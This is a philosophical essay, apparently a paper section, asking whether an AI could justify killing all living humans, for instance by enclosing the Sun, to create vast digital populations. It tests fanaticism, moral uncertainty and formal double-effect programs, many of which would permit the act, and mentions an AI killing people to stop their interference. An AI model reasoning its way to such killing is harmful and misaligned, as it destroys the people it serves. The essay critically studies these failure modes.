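Limited aggregation is much less help in the standard case, where each digital person gets a whole life. If a possible person has a claim to that life, the claim is about as strong as a living person's claim to the rest of theirs. All the claims are then relevant, and those of 10²³ possible people outweigh those of eight billion living people. We add up lives in the same way when a lifeboat can reach either one person or five, and doing so is consistent with limited aggregation.

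So the view blocks the project only if possible people have no claims, and its own definition of a claim suggests that they have none. A claim's strength depends on how much someone would gain and from what starting point, but a person who never exists has no starting point. If we accept this, the AI has no claims to set against the deaths, and it would not be permitted to kill even one person to make room for 10³⁸ future people. The objection to the project then rests on denying that possible people have claims, a position close to the procreation asymmetry, and not on any limit on adding claims together.

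Limited aggregation has internal problems too. Mann, who defends a version of it, reports in *The relevance view* Patrick Tomlin's objection that it violates plausible requirements of consistency. Its verdicts can also change when we combine two choices into one. Suppose that a paralysis counts for a fifth of a death and a lost hand for a fifth of a paralysis, and that hands are too minor to count against a death. We should then prevent six paralyses rather than one death, and save twelve hands rather than prevent two paralyses. But if a single choice decides both cases, so that we must help either both of those groups or both of the others, the hands no longer count, because there is a death on the other side. The death and two paralyses together count for seven paralyses, which outweigh the six, so we should help the groups we would have passed over in the separate choices.

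*Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* accepts that such reversals are unavoidable but denies that they are devastating. They matter more for an AI whose project has millions of parts, because the answer could depend on whether the AI treated those parts as one decision or many.

### Refusing to add lives at all

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, refuses to add up losses across people, even when the losses are lives. He imagines having a drug that can save either one person who needs all of it or five others who need a fifth each. If he had no special concern for any of them, he would toss a coin to give everyone an even chance. He would do the same if there were fifty people instead of five. Sanders extends the coin toss to a choice between one person and ten billion.

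Taurek's reason is that if five people die, each loses one life, and nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's. He asks for whom five deaths are worse than one. He thinks people who add up the losses treat human beings like valuable objects in a burning house, where it makes sense to save five instead of one because the owner cares about their combined value.

Taurek supports this by asking what David could do if he owned the drug. David may surely keep it and live, so Taurek concludes that someone else may also give it to David. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, questions a similar step in a case where we can save either one stranger's arm or another stranger's life. Taurek assumes that what we ought to do must be the same as what the owner of the arm ought to do, but the owner would be giving up his own arm and we would not. The AI is in our position because it is not protecting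 its own life, so it cannot use the excuse that David has.

Taurek's example is more useful when the five try to take the drug David already has. Taurek thinks that because none of them has a right to it, the five together have none either, and that they would be murderers if they attacked David and took it. Humanity depends on the sunlight that reaches the Earth as David depends on his drug. If no possible person has a right to that light, then 10²⁵ possible people have no right to it between them. Nobody owns the Sun, but the argument needs only the claim that we may go on using what keeps us alive.

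Refusing to add lives together would block the standard case without any calculation, but it would also weaken our objection to the deaths of eight billion people. If five deaths are no worse than one, neither are eight billion. Suppose an agent can choose whether a disaster kills half of humanity or all of it. Taurek's fair coin gives even odds of extinction. D'Alessandro considers a lottery weighted by numbers, which some philosophers prefer, but it gives only two-to-one odds against extinction. He concludes that a catastrophe cannot count as especially bad on a view of this kind.

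The coin would not reliably protect us from rivals who already exist, either. If trillions of conscious digital people would die without the Earth's sunlight, a fair coin would give humanity an even chance of survival, and a weighted lottery would give it almost none. The AI would be choosing whom to rescue, unlike the five who attack David, at least if nobody had a prior right to the sunlight.

### Fairness instead of totals

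The Catholic philosophers Germain Grisez, John Finnis and Joseph Boyle also deny that there is a total to calculate, but for a different reason. In their theory, known as new natural law, basic human goods such as life and knowledge have no common measure, so we cannot decide what to do by adding up the good and subtracting the bad. This is awkward for double effect, which requires a proportionate reason for causing harm. In *Christian Moral Principles* (1983), Grisez observes that the older theologians implied that a good and an evil could be compared but did not say how.

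His solution is to change the condition so that a reason for accepting a bad side effect is proportionate if accepting it violates none of the "modes of responsibility", his general requirements of reasonable choice. One of them is fairness. A gardener who protects a crop with a poison that might kill the neighbour's children is probably acting unfairly, because he would object if someone put his own children at the same risk. Risking the deaths of healthy children in a medical experiment is unfair too.

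When an act does pass, the good the agent is pursuing is reason enough to do it. No amount of good can make up for unfairness. Ten new lives would give the AI a reason to build its shell, and so would 10³⁸, but the larger number would not make it any fairer to kill the people already here.

The stakes can still affect whether it is reasonable to accept a risk of killing someone. Finnis, Grisez and Boyle (2001), in *"Direct" and "Indirect"*, describe a man who drives home drunk from a party to save the cost of a taxi, accepting the risk that he will run someone over. His choice is unreasonable, but accepting the same risk to take his hostess to hospital after a heart attack may well be reasonable. They also think that a hospital doctor who lets a patient die because he has gone out to complete a profitable deal may commit a graver wrong than a shopkeeper who intentionally kills a gangster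 extorting money from her.

In the standard case, the eight billion would bear all the loss and share none of the gain. They are in much the same position as the healthy children in the experiment, who would have lived if the researcher had left them alone.

Grisez draws a similar line in discussing a pregnant woman with a cancerous womb. If she and the child are both likely to die without surgery, he sees no unfairness in operating, although the child will die. If the child might survive without the surgery, he is unsure whether saving the mother is impartial. An AI whose plague cure kills everyone, but later than the plague would have, resembles the surgeon in the first situation. The standard case is closer to the second, because people would otherwise have survived.

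The usual complaint is that "fair" is too vague to settle anything. Grisez leaves the second version of the womb case open, although surgeons need an answer. Finnis and his co-authors admit that side effects are difficult to evaluate morally and that Catholic theologians have not studied the problem enough. The people who live beside the tactical bomber's factory also seem to bear the loss without sharing the gain, so the fairness test might rule out the bombing as well as the AI's project.

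One of Grisez's formulations might permit the AI's project. He says that someone acts unfairly if partiality leads him to accept bad effects that he would not otherwise accept. The gardener acts unfairly because he puts his cabbages ahead of other people's children but not ahead of his own. An AI might have no such partiality, and might be willing to switch itself off, or destroy any other population, for the same gain. If fairness requires only that an agent apply one rule to everyone, such an AI could kill everyone without acting unfairly.

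A defender would have to say that fairness also depends on what the victims could reasonably accept. Grisez's verdict on the medical experiment suggests this, since he calls the risk unfair without asking whether the researcher would enrol his own children. His later volume *Difficult Moral Questions* amends his account of the Golden Rule, so he evidently did not consider the earlier version complete.

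This fuller test separates the bomber from the AI better than the critics expect. Civilians in many countries might accept a rule that allowed raids on military targets when few bystanders would die, because the same rule could help to defend them, though a few of them would be unlucky. Nobody now alive could hope to gain from a rule that allowed an AI to kill everyone in order to create other people. The test leaves many air raids in doubt, but it can still condemn the shell. The AI could then only argue that unfairness is one more harm that enough new lives could outweigh. Grisez would reject this because he holds that the Golden Rule admits no exceptions. Someone who finds that too strict will go back to choosing a weight.

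### Whether extinction is a further loss

The harm counted so far is eight billion separate deaths. But if everyone dies, humanity also ends, and many people would think that worse than the same number of deaths in a population that survived.

The marginal benefit already accounts for the lost happiness of descendants who will never be born, but not for other losses. D'Alessandro lists several reasons for preserving humanity that he considers non-moral: extinction would end our long-term plans, cut short what one philosopher regards as an incomparably great story, and reduce the diversity of the universe. We could also hold that humanity is valuable in itself, apart from how well its members fare.

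Suppose that we treat all this as an added loss E, also measured in lives. The condition becomes

B ≥ w × (H + E)

With a weight of 1,000 and a benefit of 10²³ lives, the proportionality condition blocks the project only if H + E is more than 10²⁰. Extinction would have to be over ten billion times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. If E were only as bad as those deaths, it would double the harm the AI had to outweigh. That could change the result when the AI is choosing between killing people and housing them, but not when the alternative is a century's delay.

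Even a huge E would not protect most people, because an AI could avoid extinction by keeping a few thousand people in a habitat, or by storing frozen embryos and raising children from them later. The human species, its story and some of its diversity would survive even if the AI killed almost everybody. If that seems hardly better than killing everyone, our main objection must be to the killing rather than the extinction.

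Contractualism, a theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, supports this. On Scanlon's account, an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. According to D'Alessandro, Finneron-Burns (2017) concludes that, on such a theory, there is no obvious moral objection to human extinction if it is voluntary, for example if a generation freely decided to have no children.

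The eight billion people in the standard case have made no such decision, and each of them could reject a principle that allowed the AI to freeze them. D'Alessandro notes that, on Scanlon's view, people who will actually exist in the future are also parties to the agreement, but merely possible people presumably are not, so no one would have a competing complaint. He warns, though, that an AI completely sure of its own moral principles might dismiss human objections as unreasonable. The theory protects people only if the AI has a sensible idea of what they may reasonably reject.

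### Beings who count for more than humans

The sums so far also rest on the assumption that a digital life is worth the same as a human one. An AI might be able to create beings with far more to gain from life, who felt greater joy, understood more and never suffered from mental illness. It might also think that such beings have a higher moral status, so that even an equal benefit matters more when it goes to them. These claims are separate, since someone could accept that a being enjoys its life a thousand times as much as we do and still deny that its headache matters more than an equally painful one of ours.

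Either claim would affect the AI's choice most where sparing people seemed to take the fewest resources. Uploading everyone would displace one possible digital person for each human uploaded, so any weight above one would rule out killing them instead. If each of those possible people counted for a thousand humans, the weight would have to be above a thousand. For habitats with ordinary farms, the required weight would rise from 260 to 260,000.

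The AI might avoid the conflict by offering the improvements to people already alive. An uploaded person running on the same computer could perhaps have the same joys as a new being. But the doubts about uploading would apply here too, so the offer would not remove the conflict for everyone.

The way we treat animals is a challenge for anyone who denies that a higher being could count for more than a human. Few people who plan a hydroelectric dam count the harm to squirrels in the valley. If we justify this by saying that humans have richer lives or understand more, a being with a still richer life or greater understanding could use the same reason against us. If we say that humans count for more simply because they are human, we avoid that result, but an impartial AI may see no reason to agree.

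Perhaps moral status stops rising above some level of mental ability. Any being that can reason and plan its own life might then count equally. This would keep a superintelligence from giving our lives as little weight as we give squirrels', but it would not stop the AI from creating vast numbers of beings just above that level to outweigh our deaths. The view would also need a rule for counting minds that can merge and split, since a thousand digital people might combine into one and later separate again.

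Limited aggregation could make our claims irrelevant if a higher being would lose so much by dying that our deaths were like headaches in comparison. No number of human lives could then outweigh the life of one such being. Voorhoeve's test avoids this result, because it counts a claim as relevant if the person who holds it may put it before a stranger's stronger claim. Surely a human may save her own life instead of a stranger's, even if the stranger is much happier. Our claims would therefore still count, although enough stronger ones could outweigh them.

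The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who concluded that this part of the universe would never improve until they had removed us. As D'Alessandro reports, Williams thought it would be right for us to resist, and explained this by something like loyalty to our own species. That loyalty may give people a good reason to fight an AI that reached the same conclusion, or not to build it, but it gives the AI no reason to hold back unless its makers have given it the same loyalty.

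### One sacrifice after another

If 10²³ lives can justify killing eight billion people, it seems that an even larger number could later justify killing those 10²³. One reply is that the sacrifices must end because the reachable universe is finite.

Suppose that an AI with a harm weight of w may kill a population only to replace it with one at least w times as large. The reachable universe has about 10²¹ stars, and at 10²⁵ digital minds per star it could support about 10⁴⁶ people at once. Starting from eight billion people, an AI with a weight of 1,000 could make at most twelve such replacements, and an AI with a weight of a million could make at most six. With a weight of 1,000, the people killed along the way would total at most about a thousandth of the final population.

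The reply is correct that the total gain exceeds the total loss. But about 10⁴³ people could die, and every population except the last would have lived under the same threat as we did. The last would be safe only because the AI had run out of larger projects.

The reply also assumes that the AI can increase total welfare only by adding people. Once it had filled the reachable universe, it might discover a kind of mind that got a thousand times as much welfare from the same energy, and replace everyone with minds of that kind. Finite resources would put an end to these replacements only if the welfare that a given amount of energy can support is also limited. There may well be such a limit, but it does not follow from the finite number of stars.

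A superintelligence could avoid most of these sacrifices by planning ahead. If it knew it would later want a whole galaxy's resources for something better, it could leave the galaxy empty until then, or ask its inhabitants to agree in advance to be paused and moved. It would have to kill a population only if it was already in the way when the planning began. The people alive today are in that position, because the AI did not choose to create them.

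## Certain deaths and uncertain benefits

The standard case assumes the AI is certain of both the deaths and the good. In practice, it would be much more certain of the deaths. It could be as sure of them as we are that people cannot live without sunlight, and most would happen within months or years. Most of the new lives would begin much later, on machines that nobody has built yet, and the AI could only predict them.

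### Judging by results or by evidence

Hurka distinguishes an objective version of proportionality from a subjective one. The objective version compares the harm an act actually causes with the good it actually does. The subjective version compares the effects that were likely on the evidence the agent had at the time. Suppose a pilot bombs a bridge to keep an army from reaching a town, and the bombs kill three people who live beside it, but the army had already gone home. The raid was objectively disproportionate, but it may have been subjectively proportionate. If a pilot instead bombs a bridge on a hunch and happens to save the town, the raid was objectively proportionate but may have been subjectively disproportionate.

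The law of war follows the subjective version. Hurka quotes a protocol to the Geneva Conventions that forbids attacks expected to cause civilian losses that are excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The words "concrete and direct" also seem to exclude vague hopes that a raid will do some good in the long run. Under a similar rule, an AI could hardly justify deaths by pointing to people who might live in another galaxy in a million years.

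An agent has to rely on the subjective version when it chooses, because it does not yet know the results. But that version can excuse a terrible mistake. Suppose the AI has good evidence that its digital people will be conscious, kills everyone to make room for them, and then finds that they feel nothing. On the subjective version it acted proportionately, although eight billion people died for no benefit. We can limit this excuse by holding agents responsible for what they could easily have found out. The pilot may have had only minutes to decide, but a superintelligence could spend years on experiments first.

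Hurka points out that even the objective version requires us to estimate what each rejected alternative would have achieved. If the AI killed everyone, nobody could check its estimate of what humanity would have done if spared.

### The five standards in the manuals

Cataldo lists five standards that the Catholic manuals use to judge how grave the reason for an act must be, and one of them is how certain the bad effect is. The other four are how bad the effect is, how much it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, and how strongly the agent is obliged to prevent it.

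The standard case does badly on nearly all of these factors. The harm could hardly be worse or more certain, and it depends entirely on the act, because people would go on living if the AI did nothing. There are a few steps between the shell and the deaths, such as cold and failed harvests, but many more between the shell and a populated galaxy. The AI's obligation to prevent the deaths depends partly on its history, since an AI that people built to look after them has a duty that a passing alien would not have.

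All five standards are about the bad effect, and none discounts a good effect for being doubtful. Connell does give more weight to certain effects than to probable ones, but he does not say how much more. He cannot mean that a certain harm always outweighs a probable good. Cataldo cites Aquinas's view that a surgeon may cut off a decayed limb to preserve the rest of the body, and in such operations the patient is certain to lose the limb but only likely to recover.

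### How small a chance would be enough

The usual way to combine the size of a good with its probability is to multiply them. If p is the chance that the AI will secure the marginal benefit B, the proportionality condition becomes

p × B ≥ w × H

where H is the eight billion deaths and w is the harm weight. The smallest chance that justifies the project is therefore wH / B.

With equal weights (w = 1) and a benefit of 10²³ lives, the smallest sufficient chance is 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about one in 10¹³. For 10³⁸ lives it is about one in 10²⁸, the chance of winning a lottery with ten million tickets four times in a row. The table gives this chance for different ways of sparing people and different harm weights.

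| What the AI gives up by sparing everyone | Equal weights | w = 100 | w = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A century's delay, digital estimate | one in 10²⁸ | one in 10²⁶ | one in 10²⁵ |
| A century's delay, cautious estimate | one in 10¹³ | one in 10¹¹ | one in 10¹⁰ |
| Light through a gap in the shell | one in 560,000 | one in 5,600 | one in 560 |
| Power for habitats with ordinary farms | one in 260 | 38% | no chance is enough |

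Ordinary doubt changes the result only in the last row. An AI with a harm weight of 100 that thought its digital people had a 30% chance of being conscious would have to build the habitats. If the alternative were a century's delay, the same AI could go ahead even if it thought the project would almost certainly fail.

The AI also seems to have a reason to fear the people it spares, even if the chance that they could harm it is tiny. Christiano put the chance that humanity could seriously inconvenience an advanced civilisation at much less than one in a billion. But a billionth of 10³⁸ lives is 10²⁹, far more than the eight billion people alive today. However, killing people to gain this extra safety would use their deaths as a means, which double effect forbids.

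Just war theorists normally require a reasonable hope of success as well as proportionality. Hurka thinks proportionality already covers this, because a war with a small chance of achieving its aims has too little expected good to justify its expected harm. That is true when the good is comparable to rescuing a country. But a one in 10²⁰ chance of 10³⁸ lives has an expected value of 10¹⁸ lives. Anyone who thinks that nobody may kill on such odds therefore has to keep reasonable hope of success as a separate condition.

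### Fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) describes a donor with $2,000 to give away. The donor can save one person from malaria for certain, or fund research into computing with positronium, a kind of matter that may be everywhere in the very distant future. The research has a tiny chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. If we rank options by probability times value, the donor should fund the research, even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

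Wilkinson calls the general principle Fanaticism. Under it, for any certain good and any probability above zero, there is a finite prize large enough that a chance of winning it at that probability is better than the certain good. He admits this is very counterintuitive, but thinks our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a one in 100 chance of a false match as when the chance was one in a million.

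The main argument for Fanaticism proceeds by small steps. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, illustrate it with a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. That seems a good trade, and so does each later trade, which again multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

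Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has one of three unpleasant implications. A reckless theory implies that we should take the final ticket. A timid theory implies that we should refuse one of the trades, even though the prize could grow without limit and the probability would fall only slightly. Any other theory implies that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

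A reckless AI would be dangerous to its own digital people as well as to us. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless agent must also prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good. An AI that had killed eight billion people to make room for 10³⁸ digital people might then sacrifice those digital people for research into positronium, if the research had any chance of leading to an infinite good.

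Bradley Monton objects to Fanaticism because we live only once. Maximising expected value works well over many repeated choices, but nobody lives long enough for a one in 10²⁰ gamble to pay off. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force when people choose for themselves. But he replies that in moral choices, the world's fortunes depend on countless decisions by many people, and if all of them maximise expected value, even fanatical choices will eventually pay off. This reply is least persuasive in the standard case, because humanity can be wiped out only once, and the success of a gamble like the AI's in another galaxy does not help the people who died in this one.

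Even if Wilkinson is right, the AI needs a further premise to justify killing people. Fanaticism is about which option is better, and the donor who funds the research lets someone die but does not kill anyone. Beckstead and Thomas say they are not committed to the view that we should always choose the better prospect. So someone could agree that a tiny chance of 10³⁸ lives is better than the certain survival of eight billion people and still deny that anyone may kill the eight billion for that chance.

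### Ignoring small chances and capping value

One way to avoid recklessness is to ignore very small probabilities. An AI that ignored any chance below one in a million could not kill everyone for a one in 10¹³ chance of success. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that the simple version of this rule fails when we describe outcomes in enough detail. Ten happy years could go in billions of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, so we would have to ignore all of them.

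A better rule ignores the most extreme outcomes at both ends of the range, except to break ties. But it gives very strange results near its probability threshold. It would favor creating one life with a probability just above the threshold over creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it.

A worse problem for the AI's victims is that the rule ignores unlikely disasters as well as unlikely successes. If the AI thinks there is one chance in ten million that its project will fail and everyone will have died for nothing, a threshold of one in a million tells it to disregard that possibility. So the rule would restrain an AI that was counting on an unlikely success, but make an AI that was nearly certain of success slightly more willing to proceed.

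Another proposal is to cap the total value of creating new people. If the cap were, say, the value of saving a billion lives, eight billion deaths would outweigh the creation of any number of people, even if the AI were certain to create them. The cap would have to apply only to creating people and not to deaths, so it would be related to the procreation asymmetry.

A cap on the value of the whole world would restrain the AI much less. It would make the AI more cautious about gambles, but more good would still be better than less, so an AI that was certain of success would go ahead. Beckstead and Thomas add that such a cap makes what we should do depend on places we cannot affect. If remote galaxies were full of happy people, the world might already be close to its maximum value, and relieving extreme poverty on Earth would achieve almost nothing. By the same reasoning, killing everyone on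 Earth would do almost no harm.

Wilkinson extends this kind of objection to every view that rejects Fanaticism. He assumes that one gamble is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. He then shows that someone with a certain kind of uncertainty about how much good there was in ancient Egypt must prefer the tiny chance of an enormous prize, even if they would otherwise have refused it. On such views, whether an AI may gamble with our lives would depend on its beliefs about ancient Egypt.

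Research could make this even odder. Suppose the uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley, and the AI could resolve it by digging. The AI might know in advance that it would refuse the gamble whatever it found, but until it had dug, it would have to accept.

These difficulties are serious for anyone who wants a complete ranking of gambles, but they matter less for a rule about killing. A rule against knowingly killing bystanders without a reasonable hope of success does not rank prospects, so its threshold for the odds can be somewhat arbitrary without leading to these results. The drawback is that an AI with a 99% chance of success satisfies the rule.

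### Doubts about the estimates

The figures of 10²³ and 10³⁸ lives are estimates of how many people the stars could support, not how many will live. The larger figure can count as a benefit only if digital minds are possible and conscious, their lives are good, the probes arrive, and the civilisation survives.

Doubting each step separately helps the sceptic less than we might expect. If a project has ten independent steps, each with a one in ten chance of success, its combined chance is one in ten billion. Applied to 10³⁸ lives, that still leaves an expected 10²⁸. The sceptic would have to put the AI's chance of success at something like one in 10²⁸, and such confidence is hard to justify about anything we do not fully understand.

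The assumption that a civilisation would last is more open to doubt. If even a settled civilisation had a 10% chance of collapsing each century, it would last about ten centuries on average, while the Sun will shine for about fifty million. A gap in the shell means about 560,000 fewer possible people at any one time for each human spared. If the AI left the gap open permanently, it would therefore give up about 5.6 million century-long lives per human spared, instead of the 28 trillion or so it would give up if the civilisation lasted as long as the Sun.

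The same risk barely affects the loss from a century's delay. A civilisation that starts a century late loses about one century of settled life, whether it would have lasted ten centuries or fifty million. So doubts about how long the future will be weaken some of the AI's reasons for killing people much more than they weaken others.

### Mistakes about morality

The AI could also be wrong about what matters. D'Alessandro argues that if people must choose between a safe AI and one that seems moral, they should choose the safe one, partly because we can usually reverse a safety measure but cannot undo an extinction. Before trusting an AI's moral verdict, we would need to be confident that we chose the right rules, that training instilled them, that the AI applies them correctly, and that it approximates them well when it cannot apply them directly. He thinks we are unlikely to be nearly certain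 of all four.

A careful AI could ask the same questions about itself. If it were 99% sure of each answer, and the possible mistakes were independent, it would be about 96% sure that all of them were right. Most people would think a 4% chance of having killed everyone by mistake was far too high.

However, an AI that multiplies lives by their probability would only reduce 10³⁸ lives by 4%. Moral doubt could even push it towards killing. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that nobody may kill to create happy people, but gives a 0.1% chance to a theory that counts creating a life as much as saving one. A thousandth of 10³⁸ is 10³⁵, so if it puts both theories on one scale and maximises the expected total, it will kill everyone because of a theory it thinks is almost certainly false. Beckstead and Thomas argue more generally that an agent who handles moral uncertainty this way, and gives any credence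 to recklessness, must itself be reckless. They present this as a problem for the method.

The AI could instead act on whichever theory it thinks most likely. That would protect us from the AI in the last example but not from one that was 51% sure that new lives justify killing. Or it could refuse to do anything irreversible on this scale unless every moral theory it took seriously allowed it. This rule would stop the project, but the AI would need a principled way to decide which theories to take seriously, because almost every action violates some theory.

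D'Alessandro suspects that ordinary people already have a safeguard of this kind. If they became convinced that their favourite moral theory allowed an act that risked human extinction, they would take this as strong evidence against that version of the theory. D'Alessandro warns that we cannot rely on an AI to react the same way. It might point out that humans have an obvious interest in rejecting any theory that recommends their deaths.

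### Waiting to find out

The AI can build the lethal shell later but cannot bring people back, so it has a reason to look for mistakes first. Frozen embryos or brain scans would not remove this reason, because people grown from the embryos would not be the people who died, and copies made from the scans might not be either.

How long the AI should wait depends on what the mistake would ruin. Suppose it might have misunderstood what makes a life good, so that its whole project would be worthless. Ord estimates that a year's delay loses about one part in five billion of what we could reach. If the AI thought there was a one in a million chance of such a mistake, and waiting would certainly reveal it, a delay of up to 5,000 years would be worthwhile. A one in a trillion chance would justify a delay of less than two days.

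These figures assume a very long future. If civilisation faced a 10% risk of collapse every century whatever the AI did, a century's delay would lose about a tenth of the expected future, so waiting that long would make sense only if it removed a one in ten chance of error. If we expect a shorter future, a permanent gap in the shell does less harm, but a delay loses a larger share of that future.

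The AI would have much less reason to wait if it had the harm weight wrong but its digital people would still live well. Even if a century's delay were certain to reveal the mistake, the AI would lose at least 10²³ future lives to save eight billion people. With a weight of 1,000, those eight billion deaths count only as much as the loss of 8 × 10¹² lives, so it would not wait.

An AI that is nearly certain of success therefore has a strong reason to investigate before it starts, but not necessarily a reason to keep people alive after the investigation. Living people would be useful during the investigation because they are the clearest examples the AI has of conscious beings whose lives can go well or badly, and some of them might notice an error it had missed. If the AI thought it had learned everything it could from them, the argument from irreversibility would give it almost no reason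 to wait.

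## Writing the proportionality condition into a machine

A programmer has to state the proportionality condition in a form that a computer can check, whereas a theologian can ask for a proportionately grave reason and leave the details to judgment. Few people have tried. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 papers and listed three that turned double effect into a working framework, compared with seven for utilitarianism. Bentzen (2016), in *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas*, reduced the question of whether a robot may do something to whether a logical formula is true.

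### Double effect in formal logic

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use a logic with symbols for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. They describe the world as a set of states that hold at particular times, such as a certain person's being dead. Each act starts some states and ends others. A theorem-proving program then helps to check the act against four clauses:

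1. The agent's background knowledge does not prove that the act is forbidden.
2. The act's net utility is greater than some fixed positive amount, γ.
3. The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones.
4. No bad effect is a means to a good one.

The first clause permits any action that nobody has thought to forbid, so building the shell satisfies that clause if the AI's background knowledge contains no ban on enclosing the Sun.

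For the third clause, the program works out the agent's intentions from its duties. If an agent knows its situation and believes that it ought to bring something about in that situation, it also intends to bring it about. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord warn that we cannot always infer intentions from a utility function. Winning a million dollars has high utility, but most people do not intend to win it because they know it is out of reach. The two also imagine a pair of self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can, so only the other complies with double effect. Anyone checking an AI therefore needs some access to its intentions, and an inspector who can only ask the AI what it intends has to trust the answer.

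The clause about means uses a deletion test. The program removes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect and checks whether the good effect still happens. If it does not, the bad effect was a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that this definition is far from perfect.

The test works quite well for some of the ways an AI could kill everyone. If we delete the people from the description of a Dyson shell, the shell collects just as much power, so their deaths are a side effect. If we delete the people whose bodies the AI burns, it loses the fuel, so their deaths count as a means even if the AI says it wanted only the carbon. But the test seems to fail when the AI kills people to stop them from interfering. If we delete them, nobody interferes and the project succeeds, so their deaths don't count as a means. The clause about intention might still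 prohibit this killing, but only if the program could prove that the AI intended the people to die and not merely to be unable to act.

### Proportionality as a fixed surplus

The second clause is the proportionality condition. In symbols, an act at time t passes if

Σ (from y = t + 1 to H) [ Σ μ(f, y) for the states f it starts − Σ μ(f, y) for the states f it ends ] > γ

Here μ(f, y) is the utility of state f at time y, and H is the horizon, the last moment the program takes into account.

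Govindarajulu and Bringsjord test their clauses on two cases in which a trolley is heading for two people. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can stop it by pushing that person in front of it. Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has 0, and γ is 0.5. Both acts save two people and kill one, a net gain of one life, so both pass the proportionality clause. Switching the trolley also passes the other three clauses. Pushing the person fails the clause about means, because the trolley stops only if there is a body on the track. The program simulates each act in about a second.

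In the standard case, these utilities forbid the AI from building the shell, because doing so would cause eight billion deaths at −1 each and the new lives would count as 0. But the same utilities could also forbid a harmless shell, because the digital people might eventually die and each of their deaths would count as −1.

An engineer who wanted the AI to care about future people would give each new life a positive utility, say +1. By Bostrom's estimate for digital minds, the surplus over eight billion deaths is about 10²⁵, far more than 0.5. Even his cautious estimate of ten billion people per star gives a surplus of two billion, so the AI is permitted to kill eight billion people to create ten billion. Building the shell passes all four clauses, because nobody has forbidden it, the AI intends the new lives, and the deaths are a side effect.

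The result depends almost entirely on the utility function μ. The engineer who sets its values decides whether creating happy lives counts as a good, and how much, which is the disputed question behind the procreation asymmetry. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say they are not concerned for now with where the utility function comes from.

Raising γ does not help much, because γ adds the same margin whether one person dies or everyone does, whereas the harm weight w makes the required margin grow with the number of victims. With a γ of one million, an AI could not kill one person to save a million, but it could kill eight billion people to create 8.002 billion. To block the shell at the digital estimate, γ would have to be about 10²⁵, and the AI then could not divert a trolley from everyone on Earth onto one person.

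The choice of horizon can also determine whether the program permits the shell. Suppose that everyone dies in the first year and the first digital people start to live twenty years later. With a horizon of ten years, the program counts all the deaths and none of the new lives, and forbids the shell. With a horizon of a thousand years, it permits the shell. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe a longer horizon as giving a stronger version of the principle, and they allow an infinite one. A longer horizon does strengthen the clauses about intentions and means, because they cover every moment up to the horizon, but it can make the proportionality clause much weaker.

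The formula also leaves out the least-harm requirement. It requires only that the lethal shell do enough good, without comparing it with a shell that leaves people alive. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state a fifth clause in words, which says that if an act has bad effects, the agent would rather be in a different situation and not have to perform it, so that the act is unavoidable. This comes closer to what we want, since an AI that could house everyone in habitats does not have to kill them. But the clause requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer in other circumstances, and they leave it for future work. They also have no mechanism for uncertainty, so the program treats the new lives as just as certain as the deaths.

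*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola 2021) uses the same clauses. It proposes an AI that controls guns and locks them against murderers. The AI starts from a rule against killing and lifts it if it can prove that double effect permits the shot. In one simulation, it lets the police shoot an attacker to save four officers. An AI that had this override and assigned positive utility to new lives would also lift its rule against killing for the shell.

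### Proportionality without a margin

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, built a simpler version for a robot called IMMANUEL. They represent each situation as a network of causes, in which every action and consequence is either true or false and has a whole-number utility. One thing causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. The robot adds up the utilities of everything its action causes, and the proportionality condition requires only that the total be greater than zero.

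In their trolley case, the death of one person counts −1 and the survival of five counts +5, so the total is +4 and the robot may throw the switch. In another case, a care robot could get an old man to exercise by falsely telling him that it will be junked if he doesn't. His false belief counts −1 and his health counts +5, so the lie is proportionate, but the robot may not tell it because the false belief is a means to his health. The standard case gives a total of about 10²⁵, and the deaths are not a means, so the same rules would let the robot build a shell that froze the Earth.

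The definition of a cause can also leave harm out of the calculation. In their third example, a boat with four people aboard is about to sink, and the crew can save three of them by throwing the heaviest overboard. The robot permits this because he would have drowned anyway, so the act does not cause his death. That is defensible for a sinking boat, but suppose a careless engineer has the network record only whether each person is dead by the year 2200. Nearly everyone now alive will be dead by then whatever the AI does, so by this definition the shell would cause hardly any deaths, and the AI would have almost nothing to weigh against the new lives. To avoid this, the engineer would also have to record when each person dies.

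Lindner and colleagues let the robot be unsure what is good. It starts with four equally likely models, one for each combination of baking a cake and killing three people being good or bad, and learns from seeing people praise cakes and punish killings. After it sees one cake praised and one killing punished, the probability it gives to double effect permitting the killing falls from 50% to 20%. Unlike an expected total, this probability does not depend on how many lives are at stake. An AI that was 99.9% sure that nobody may kill to create people would give the shell a 0.1% probability of being permissible, however many people it would create. But the AI would still need a rule for how probable it must be that an act is permissible before it goes ahead.

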